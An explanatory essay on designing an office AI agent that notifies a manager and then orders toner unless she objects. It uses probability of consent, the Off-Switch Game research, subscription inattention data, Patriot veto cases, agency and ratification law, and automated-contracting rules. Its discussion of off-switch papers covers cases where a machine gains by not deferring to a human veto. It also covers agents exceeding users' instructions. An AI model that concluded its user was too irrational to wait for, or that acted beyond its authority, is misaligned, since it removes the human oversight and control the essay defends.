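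The harm from delay rarely grows at a steady rate. If the user has two weeks' supply of cartridges, waiting a few days does no harm, but waiting until the last one runs out does a great deal. In that case, the agent should base the deadline on the date by which it must order, and use the time before then to get an answer.

People do not notice messages at a steady rate either. If the manager is in a meeting until two o'clock, the hours before two contribute almost nothing to *s*. If the agent can see her calendar, it can count only the hours when she is free.

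### Adding an "approve now" button

The arrangement works better if the manager can end the wait by approving the order. Suppose she answers every notice she sees and approves any unwanted order she misjudges. With a three-hour deadline, the average delay falls to about an hour and a half, and the expected cost falls from $30 to $23.

But three hours is then no longer the best deadline. Everyone who has seen the notice has already answered, so if the deadline passes without an answer, the user has not seen it. Waiting longer is worthwhile for the same reason that waiting the first three hours was. With these numbers, the expected cost keeps falling as the wait gets longer and is lowest when the agent waits indefinitely. The design is then an approval gate, with an expected cost of $15 plus the cost of answering.

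The button also changes what silence shows. Let *b* be the chance that she presses it after seeing a notice of an order she wants. Silence can now follow a wanted order only if she missed the notice or did not bother to press, so the formula becomes:

*P*(wants it, given silence) = *p*(1 − *sb*) / [*p*(1 − *sb*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *sd*)]

If she is as likely to press "approve now" for an order she wants as to object to one she doesn't, *b* equals *d*, and the chance stays at 90% however long she is silent. If she always presses the button when she wants the order, three hours of silence lowers the chance to 87%. A manager who usually approves within an hour but hasn't today probably hasn't looked.

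Adding this button speeds up approvals, though it also makes silence weaker evidence of acceptance. That is usually a good trade, but once a user starts pressing the button regularly, the agent should remind her if she hasn't responded by the deadline instead of going ahead.

### The off-switch game

AI safety researchers have studied the closely related problem of why a machine would let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a robot and a human.

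The robot moves first. It can act without giving the human a chance to intervene, tell her its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either presses the off switch or lets it continue. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain about *U*, the action's value to her. Switching off is worth zero.

Let *π*(*U*) be the chance that she lets an action of value *U* go ahead, and let E stand for an average over the robot's uncertainty. The benefit of waiting is:

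*Δ* = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

The first term is the value of letting her decide. The second is the value of the robot's best choice by itself, which is to act if the action is good on average and otherwise switch off.

Suppose a toner order is worth $100 to the office if the manager wants it and loses $500 if she doesn't. If there is a 90% chance that she wants it, an agent that orders without giving her a chance to object gains $90 − $50, or $40 on average. If she sees every proposal and always decides correctly, only the wanted orders go through, and the average gain is $90. Her veto therefore adds $50.

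Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting alone, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compare this to the result in decision theory that free information cannot harm someone who uses it well.

People make mistakes, of course. The researchers modeled a human who is more likely to decide wrongly when little is at stake, with a parameter *β* for how error-prone she is:

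*π*(*U*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)]

If *β* is $100, the manager allows 73% of the wanted toner orders and less than 1% of the unwanted ones. The value of her veto falls from $50 to about $25, mainly because she stops so many wanted orders. If *β* is $500, she allows 55% of the wanted orders and 27% of the unwanted ones. *Δ* is then about −$4, so the robot would do slightly better without her veto. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

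They also derived a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

*Δ* = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

*π*′ measures how sharply her willingness to allow an action rises with the action's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions closely follow what is good for her. If she presses the switch at random, *π*′ is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting.

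The game leaves out absence, which is different from error. The human always learns what the robot intends and has no deadline for objecting. If the manager is away and the agent takes her silence as acceptance, every order goes through, including the unwanted ones. The value is then $40, the same as if the agent acted alone, so her veto adds nothing. With the three-hour window, she stops 70% of the unwanted orders, which raises the value to $75. After subtracting the $15 cost of the delay, the gain is $20, the same as the difference between $50 and $30 in the first table.

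An agent that made this calculation for itself could decide that its user was too irrational to wait for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is certain about a person's preferences should wait for her only if she is perfectly rational. They warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will get little done. An office agent should not get to choose whether to wait, which is one more reason for software outside the AI model to enforce the window.

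Later researchers relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the robot any beliefs and the human any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's best choice still depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the original result requires human feedback to be free. The toner example illustrates why, since at $5 an hour the best window can be zero even for a manager who makes no mistakes.

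Garber and colleagues themselves studied what happens when the human and the machine know different things. In one of their examples, an AI assistant has some code that will delete a user's files. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the user knows which version of the operating system she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

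| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks but cannot say which code it has. The user's best policy is to agree if she has version 2.0 and refuse if she has version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. So even a fully cooperative assistant working for a perfectly rational user can have a reason to act without asking her.

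If the assistant told her which code it has, she would choose correctly in all four cases, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. But they also found cases where giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, made the assistant defer less. In the office, then, a longer window cannot make up for a vague notice. The agent knows the price and the supplier, the manager knows about the boxes in the cupboard, and she needs both to decide.

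### Subscriptions that people forget to cancel

The toner example assumed that the manager stops 70% of unwanted orders within three hours. Evidence from subscriptions suggests that people can do much worse, even when they have a month.

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) studied ten American subscription services using records from a large payment card network. A subscription normally renews if the customer does nothing. But when her card expires or she loses it, she usually has to enter new details, so doing nothing ends the subscription. If people were keeping only the subscriptions they wanted, replacing a card should make little difference to how many subscriptions end.

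The share of customers still subscribed fell by about 8 percentage points a month around a card replacement, compared with 2 points in other months.

The economists then estimated how often customers must have been paying attention to produce this pattern. On average, customers had an 18% chance of paying attention in any month, which means they made an active decision about once every five or six months. The chance ranged from 4% to 50% across the services. Compared with full attention, inattention raised the sellers' revenue by 87% on average, and by 14% to 230% depending on the service. For the service with the 230% increase, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months instead of 3.9.

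These figures assume that an attentive customer always cancels a subscription she no longer wants. A model in which customers notice every charge but find canceling too much trouble fits the data almost as well, and under that model revenue rises by 120% on average. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, but they cannot separate the two effects. In the terms used here, they can estimate *sd* but not *s* or *d* separately.

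If *sd* is 0.18, a month of silence raises a 90% chance to only about 92%. An agent's notice should do better than a line on a card statement because it arrives separately and names a deadline, but it would be unwise to assume that it does ten times better.

Strulov-Shlain's *Discussion*, a set of slides on the study, points out that the remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people don't notice, the agent needs a better channel or a longer window. If objecting is a nuisance, more time will do little, and the designer should make it easier to say no. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring customers to make an active choice every six months would remove about 45% of the extra revenue from inattention. A manager's agreement that expires unless she renews it works the same way.

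### Seconds to stop a missile

Operators of the Patriot, an American air-defense missile system, have had far less time to object. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

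Published accounts differ on how much time Patriot operators had. Citing an Army command, Cummings (2006) writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that they had "ten seconds to veto a computer solution". The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the Patriot crew in the Tornado case about one minute to decide. A Patriot officer told AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, that operators can have as little as 30 seconds. These figures may well describe different threats or ways of operating the system.

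According to the British summary of the Tornado case, the crew launched the missile, so the case is not a clear example of a missed veto. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. The British investigators concluded that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They also blamed other failures, including a fault in the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly.

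The F-18 case is closer to notify-then-act. After the Tornado incident, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Hawley writes that the officer did not know or had forgotten that the units were in automatic mode, where a ready launcher would fire at once.

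An office agent could fail in the same way at much lower stakes. Suppose somebody pauses all orders during a chat outage and clicks "resume" the next morning. If the deadlines kept running overnight, the agent will place every order immediately. Lifting a pause should restart each objection window with a new notice.

The Patriot operators were sitting at their consoles, so distance from the screen was not the problem. One Army general described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a system that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. Cummings describes an experiment in which 39 of 40 people followed incorrect automated advice that they could have checked. In a later experiment, people who had to justify their performance made fewer such errors.

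A person who sees a notice therefore also needs time to work out whether it is wrong. The toner formula leaves this time out by treating *d* as fixed, but it can be added to the window. If the manager needs half an hour to check the cupboard, no objection can arrive in the first half hour, and the best window grows from 3.0 hours to 3.5. For a user at her screen who needs three minutes to read a plan, it grows from two and a half minutes to five and a half. The developer who stopped to think about Claude Code's questions, and found that it had already moved on, needed this extra time.

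### Measuring it in practice

A designer can estimate *p* and *τ* by running an approval gate for the first few months. The manager's answers show how many orders she wants, and the display records show how quickly she sees the requests.

It is harder to measure how many unwanted orders go through, because a log of objections doesn't record them. Einav and colleagues could detect unwanted subscriptions only because card replacement forced customers to choose. A designer can create the same test by having the agent ask for an explicit yes on one order in ten, chosen at random. Suppose the user refuses 10% of those orders but objects to only 3% of the others. She is then stopping about three in ten of the unwanted orders, so *sd* is 0.3, and her silence raises the chance that she wants an order from 90% to 93%, instead of to 97%.

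Even this estimate is probably too generous, because people also approve things they should refuse, as Yan's participants often did. An office with three orders a week would need years to collect enough refusals, so the agent's maker would have to combine results from many consenting offices.

The agent does have one advantage over the card network, which is that its display records let the designer estimate *s* and *d* separately.

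## What silence does after the agent has acted

At 3:00 p.m. on Tuesday nobody has objected, so the agent orders five cartridges from Harlow Office Supply for $492. The manager first reads the notice at 4:20. She found three boxes of toner in the cupboard that morning and doesn't want any more. Does the office have to pay?

Harlow received an explicit order, so it does not have to rely on the manager's silence. It only has to show that the order binds the office.

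The office and the agent's maker may separately disagree about whether the agent had permission to order, and the maker will point to the four hours in which the manager said nothing.

The law of agency covers both relationships. Judges developed it for people, so we will assume for now that a human assistant sent the notice and placed the order.

### Actual and apparent authority

American lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, whose main rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under § 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority for an act if, when he does it, he reasonably believes from what the principal has told or shown him that she wants him to do it. Instructions never cover everything, so actual authority includes implied authority, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes as authority to do what the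 legal agent reasonably understands the task to require. An assistant authorized to order toner may also agree to a normal delivery charge, but not to a two-year subscription.

The assistant had actual authority at three o'clock because the manager had agreed to the arrangement, the notice had reached the office chat, and four working hours had passed. Her message at 4:20 can't revoke authority he had already used.

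She could have stopped him earlier. Section 3.10 lets a principal revoke actual authority whatever they have agreed, and the revocation takes effect when the legal agent has notice of it. The reason, which *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes from the *Restatement*'s commentary, is that a principal's right of control depends on being able to assess, instruct and dismiss the legal agent throughout. Under this rule, an objection that she sends at 2:59 and he receives at 3:01 comes too late, so an agent that judges objections by when she sent them is more generous than the law requires.

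Silence about past acts can also create authority for later ones. Section 43 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Agency* treats a principal's acquiescence in a series of acts as a sign that she authorizes similar acts in the future. Suppose the assistant adds a $12 pack of screen wipes to every toner order. The manager sees the wipes on each invoice, pays and says nothing. By the sixth order, the assistant can reasonably believe that she wants them. If the invoices had called them "sundries", he would have no basis for that belief, because she could not acquiesce in something she didn't know about.

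Under § 2.03, apparent authority, which English lawyers often call ostensible authority, exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. If the office opened an account with Harlow for the assistant to use and has paid the last ten invoices for his orders, Harlow can reasonably assume that the assistant may buy toner. If the assistant then spends $800, ignoring a $500 limit that Harlow has never heard of, he has no actual authority, but the office probably has to pay. The assistant's own assurance that he had permission would not have been enough to create apparent authority.

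Under § 3.11, apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends. If the manager tells the assistant to stop ordering but does not tell Harlow, Harlow may still be able to hold the office to the assistant's next order.

The manager's silence toward a supplier can make the office liable in one situation. Suppose the assistant orders $3,000 of headed paper without permission. The manager finds out, realizes that the printer believes the office wants it, and lets the printer go ahead. Under § 2.05, the office may have to cover the printer's loss even if it never did anything to make the assistant look authorized. This is a fair exception to the idea that people need not answer messages they didn't ask for, because the manager knows the printer is about to spend money on an order placed in her office's name and could prevent it with one phone call.

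### Approving an act afterwards

A principal can also adopt an unauthorized act afterward, which lawyers call ratification. Section 4.01, which the American Law Institute quotes in its note on a Ninth Circuit case, defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then has the same effect as if the principal had authorized it. She can ratify it by saying so, or by conduct from which others can reasonably assume she consents.

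That conduct can include staying silent for too long. Harris studied fifteen Supreme Court decisions in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* and concluded that courts may treat an act as the principal's if she knew the material facts and then approved the act, tried to take advantage of it, or waited too long to object.

The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, appears stricter. It requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events, which seems to leave little room for silence. The two are easier to reconcile if delay serves as evidence of a decision. Someone who knows exactly what happened and doesn't object, despite having had time to, has probably decided to accept it, but someone who never opened the report has made no decision.

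Section 4.06 protects a principal who approves without knowing the facts. Suppose the assistant orders 50 cartridges instead of five and reports, "Toner ordered." The manager replies, "Great, thanks." She doesn't know the bill is nearly $5,000, so her reply does not ratify the order. The protection applies only if she was unaware that she lacked the facts. If she had written, "Don't bother me with details, whatever you bought is fine," she would have knowingly taken the risk of approving without them.

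Ratification also has to cover the whole transaction. She can't ratify the purchase of five cartridges and reject the other 45 unless Harlow agrees to split the order.

If she keeps all 50 boxes because sending them back would cost $400, Harlow's sale stands. But under § 4.02, a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss may still hold the legal agent responsible. She can cite this rule if anyone argues that keeping the boxes shows she approved of the mistake.

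The person whose act she ratifies must also have acted, or claimed to act, on her behalf. In the case from the American Law Institute's note, a company called AC Referral sent an unauthorized text-message advertisement, and the plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified it. The court applied the rule that nobody can ratify the act of someone who was not their legal agent and did not claim to be. So if Harlow ships toner that nobody ordered, it has only made an offer, and the office has nothing to ratify.

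Under some state codes, ratification depends on a benefit as well as silence. Under the Louisiana Civil Code's *Ratification* (1984), a person tacitly ratifies an obligation by accepting its benefit while knowing about it. Section 2310 of the California Civil Code similarly allows ratification by keeping the benefit "with notice" of the act, if spoken permission would have been enough to authorize it. A colleague who loads a cartridge into the printer gives the office a benefit, but this doesn't show what the manager knew.

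### A customer who complained only by word of mouth

Harry Binder ran Modern Settings, a company that made jewelry parts. In 1982 he put $2.3 million into a trading account at Prudential-Bache. Under his customer agreement, account statements became conclusive unless he objected in writing within ten days after the firm sent them.

In June 1983 Binder told his broker, Gary Adornato, to sell the account's options on Coleco stock. Adornato said in July that he would sell them by the end of the week, but he made more trades in Coleco options instead and began to avoid Binder. The monthly statements for June and July showed the trades. Binder complained to a vice-president of a sister company in July and to Adornato's supervisor in August, but never in writing. The trial judge thought these complaints were enough and held the firm liable for $134,849.69 for unauthorized trading.

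The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed that part of the judgment in *Modern Settings, Inc. v. Prudential-Bache Securities, Inc.* (1991). Judge Lumbard wrote that the clause stops a customer from waiting to see whether a trade makes money before deciding whether to disown it, and that requiring a written complaint spares courts "swearing contests" over who said what. He acknowledged that courts might apply such clauses more flexibly where the customer is much less sophisticated than the firm, and that a broker who lulls a customer into not complaining might lose the clause's protection.

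The result still seems harsh, because the supervisor knew in August that Binder was unhappy. But Binder was an awkward plaintiff, because on August 25 he had signed a power of attorney for Adornato and back-dated it to June. He did this because he did not want anyone to go to jail.

The clause Binder signed, which said what his silence would mean, mattered a great deal. In the Second Circuit's *Leviten v. Bickley, Mandeville & Wimple* (1929), the customer had only received a confirmation slip after each trade, and he denied reading any of them. He testified that the broker's representative had promised to warn him before closing out his trades. The court held that the slips were not part of the original contract. To add their terms, the broker had to prove that Leviten knew them and understood that they applied to him, and receipt alone was not enough to prove this.

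Courts have continued to follow *Modern Settings*. In a 1997 ruling, *Memorandum & Order*, Judge Jones dismissed the claim of a millionaire physician who had held at least 15 brokerage accounts and routinely followed his broker's advice without hesitation. Jones thought that after six years of evidence-gathering, the case had come down to one side's word against the other's, exactly what Lumbard had wanted to prevent.

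Lumbard's reasons for a ten-day clause apply poorly to an agent that orders toner, though its maker might want such a clause. The manager can't make money by waiting to see whether the price of cartridges goes up. The chat log records what she wrote and when, and if she phones the maker's support line instead, the maker can write that down. The reasons are stronger for an agent that trades shares, since its user could keep the profitable trades and disown the rest. Even then, the number of confirmations is a worry. Pollack (1993), in *In Re Drexel Burnham Lambert Group, Inc*, had to consider whether a construction company had ratified about 3,000 trades by failing to object over four and a half years. Software could make that many trades in a week, and each confirmation would start its own deadline.

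### Confirmations, accounts and goods that people keep

Several other rules penalize people who receive a document or a delivery and do not respond.

| Rule | Time to object | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Written confirmation between merchants (UCC § 2-201(2)) | Ten days after receipt | The recipient loses the defense that the contract was not in writing |
| German commercial confirmation letter | Without undue delay, usually a few days | The letter's terms generally become the contract's terms |
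| Account stated | A reasonable time | The recipient is taken to admit that the balance is right |
| Services accepted or goods used (*Restatement (Second) of Contracts* § 69) | A reasonable opportunity to reject services | The recipient may have to pay on the offered terms |

In American law, a contract to sell goods for $500 or more usually needs written evidence. If one merchant sends another a written confirmation, and the recipient has reason to know what it contains but stays silent for ten days, the recipient can no longer object that the contract lacks written evidence. The sender still has to prove that they made a deal. The toner cost $492, so this order needs no written evidence anyway.

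A German confirmation letter can fix the terms even where it departs from what the two businesses had said to each other. The sender loses this advantage if he knowingly misstated the deal, or departed from it so far that he could not expect the other side to agree.

An account stated concerns the size of a debt. If Harlow bills the office for $492 and the office keeps the bill for months without objecting, a court may treat the silence as agreement that the sum is correct. The bill does not create a debt for toner that the office never ordered or received.

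Under the § 69 exceptions in the last row, people become liable by taking or using something, such as the work of a window cleaner they could have sent away.

New York judges developed a similar rule for brokers who arrange sales and send each side a note of the deal. According to *In re the Arbitration between J. K. Knitting Mills, Inc. & Dorgin*, a prompt objection, or the lack of one, provides "a useful, objective test" of whether the broker had authority. Judges needed such a test because brokers usually received their authority orally. The toner agent's authority is in a written message from the manager, so there is much less reason to infer it from her later silence.

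These rules mostly apply to people in business who receive a specific document from the other party. Suppose Harlow emails a confirmation of five cartridges for $492, and the office doesn't reply for two weeks. If they later argue about the price, the silence is decent evidence for Harlow. But the confirmation may well have gone to an inbox that only the AI agent reads. The office could have trouble convincing Harlow that it never saw its own mail. Even so, the agent's maker can't count that silence as the manager's approval. The agent should forward such confirmations to her, especially if they differ from the notice.

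### When the legal agent is a piece of software

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a legal agent is a person who agrees to act for a principal. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents at common law.

Scholars disagree about whether courts should apply agency rules to AI agents. Some have suggested treating them as "constructive agents". Bellia objects that the resulting relationship would be "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". *Governing AI Agents* suggests a compromise in which the case for using agency rules becomes stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

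The Ninth Circuit took the instrument view in August 2026, though not in a contract case. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser used an AI agent to log into customers' Amazon accounts and place orders for them. Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) reports that the court threw out a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The court reasoned that the agent was "a tool, not a person" under the federal computer-access statute, and that the user was the one who had accessed Amazon's servers. It left Amazon free to bring contract claims, so it did not decide who is responsible for an order the user never wanted.

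The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has enacted, allows programs to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. The United Nations commission on trade law takes the same approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Article 5 prevents anyone from escaping a contract solely because no person reviewed the system's actions (UNCITRAL, 2025). Harlow therefore does not need to show that the manager saw the order.

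Article 7 attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties to the contract have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. This is harsher on the office than the rule for a human assistant. Harlow would need apparent authority, or something like it, to hold the office to an order that an assistant placed beyond his instructions, whereas the same order placed by software may count as the office's own.

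Article 8 offers a limited rule on surprises for countries that want one. The supplier cannot rely on the order if the office could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the office did not expect it. This might cover an order for 500 cartridges from an office with one printer, but it would not cover an order for eight instead of five, because nothing about that order would seem odd to Harlow.

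The office can reduce this risk by telling Harlow about the $500 limit and agreeing that any larger order needs a message from the manager. The manager's silence then cannot make an $800 order binding. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a technical version, in which the agent carries a verifiable record of its authority.

The European Law Institute, an organization of lawyers and scholars, has been drafting contract terms for businesses that want to settle these matters themselves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the institute has not approved, offers four ways to deal with an unexpected action.

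- Under option A, the action does not bind the business that used the system, and silence changes nothing.
- Under option B, the business must object promptly, and the two sides then review the action together.
- Under option C, the business must give prompt notice, either to reject the action or to adopt it.
- Under option D, the action binds the business unless it promptly gives notice that it rejects it.

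Option C does not specify what happens if the business gives neither notice. Option D fills that gap by treating silence as acceptance of something nobody expected. This gives the supplier useful certainty, but the draft does not specify whether "promptly" runs from the action or from when a person discovers it. If it runs from the action, an office could become bound by a mistake before anyone there knew about it, a result much like the one § 4.06 is meant to prevent. A business that chooses option D should add that the time starts when a responsible person receives a report of the facts.

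A separate set of model rules, also not law, gives consumers more protection. The European Law Institute's members adopted these rules on April 15, 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 requires suppliers of digital assistants to keep the consumer in control, for instance by having her confirm a transaction or giving her a chance to object. Approval gates and notify-then-act are therefore both acceptable in principle. Article 22 limits the consumer's responsibility when the assistant departs from what she could reasonably expect.

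Sophia Tang, a law professor who spoke at the institute's webinar, worried that this could be unfair to traders when someone else's assistant behaves unpredictably. She has a point, since Harlow can't see what the user told the assistant. But the user often can't predict what it will do either, and its supplier is usually in the best position to prevent the mistake.

### Who pays for a mistake

The bank is unlikely to help. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that American law presumes a consumer authorized an electronic transfer if she gave an agent her credentials, even if the agent did more than she intended. A business is generally bound by a payment order if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Consumers have somewhat more room to dispute credit card purchases, usually at the merchant's expense.

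According to Mondaq, the law is largely settled on disputes between users and banks, but not on disputes between users and the makers of agents. A human assistant who exceeds his authority can be personally liable, but software has no money, so the manager has to claim against its maker. The maker's terms of service may well limit what she can recover.

Such disputes may depend on who kept the better records. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that in many of them, who pays will be hard to separate from what each side can prove. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Harlow's records will show an order for $492, but only the office's agreement with the agent shows the $500 limit, the list of suppliers and the four hours'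 notice.

### The late objection to the toner

The agent should report the order as soon as it has placed it:

> **I ordered the toner at 3:00 p.m. because nobody replied to my 11:00 a.m. notice.** The order is for five black cartridges from Harlow for $492, as I described in the notice. If you don't want them, you can reply "cancel". Harlow will cancel the order for free until it ships, usually tomorrow morning.

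The report should begin with anything that differs from the notice. "Ordered the toner as planned" would be a bad report if Harlow had added a subscription, because the manager could read it and say nothing without knowing about the subscription.

At 4:20 she writes, "We have three boxes in the cupboard." Legally, this is too late, because the agent had permission at three o'clock and the office has a contract with Harlow. But Harlow still allows free cancellation. Her message does not quite say "cancel", but the agent should cancel first and can then ask what she means. If it has misunderstood her, it can send a new notice tomorrow and the toner will come a little later, but if it waits for an answer and she goes home, the cartridges will ship. It should wait for Harlow to confirm the cancellation before telling her that the order is canceled.

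If she writes at 11 a.m. on Wednesday instead, the cartridges have probably shipped. Returning the unopened boxes costs $15, and keeping them means paying for toner that the office will eventually use. The agent should ask her which she prefers. The office bears the $15 because the agent gave her the four hours she had agreed to. By the following Monday, somebody may have opened a box. Harlow would then take back the other four for $15, and the office would keep one cartridge that cost about $98.

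An office in the European Union would be in much the same position. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a 14-day right to withdraw from contracts made at a distance, but only consumers have that right, so an office has to rely on what its supplier allows.

Suppose that the chat service failed at 11 a.m. and a fault caused the agent to order the toner anyway. The manager learns of the order only when the boxes arrive on Thursday. She had agreed that silence would count as acceptance only after a notice, and she received none, so the agent had no permission. Harlow could not have known that, and the office probably still has to pay for the boxes or return them. Any claim for the $15 would then be against the agent's maker. The maker may argue that she did not object until Thursday, but she had received neither a notice nor a report, so she did not know there was an order to object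 to.

Her position hardly changes if she opens a box on Thursday because she assumes a colleague ordered it. Harlow can fairly charge for a cartridge the office has used, but she has not excused the missing notice, because she doesn't know about it. A designer should have the agent tell her explicitly that it ordered without giving her the notice she was entitled to.

If the user objects late to an email the agent has already sent to a client, the agent can draft a correction. It should let her approve the text before sending it, since a second email she hasn't seen could make things worse.

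The agent should accept a late objection in any form, including a remark to a colleague who passes it on, and should record it even when nothing can be undone. A complaint two days later is often the only sign that an order logged as "no objection" was a mistake. If the software rejects the complaint as too late, the designer will keep believing that the manager wanted everything that was ordered.

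The log should link the agreement, the notice, the order, the report and any later objection, and it should separate the user's decisions from the agent's. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The agent may then choose a nonrefundable fare and add travel insurance. The user approved only the budget, but without a record nobody can tell later that the agent made the other choices. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms that a merchant offered and the agent accepted, and it holds unusual or expensive purchases until a person approves them.

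An agent should not treat silence about a report as approval if nobody has read the report. Suppose the agent sends the manager a list of 14 small purchases every Friday. If she opens the list, sees the envelopes and says nothing for months, the agent has some reason to think she is content for it to keep buying envelopes. If she has not opened the list since August, the agent should log 14 purchases a week with no complaints and no approvals, and it should not use those purchases to justify a higher spending limit.
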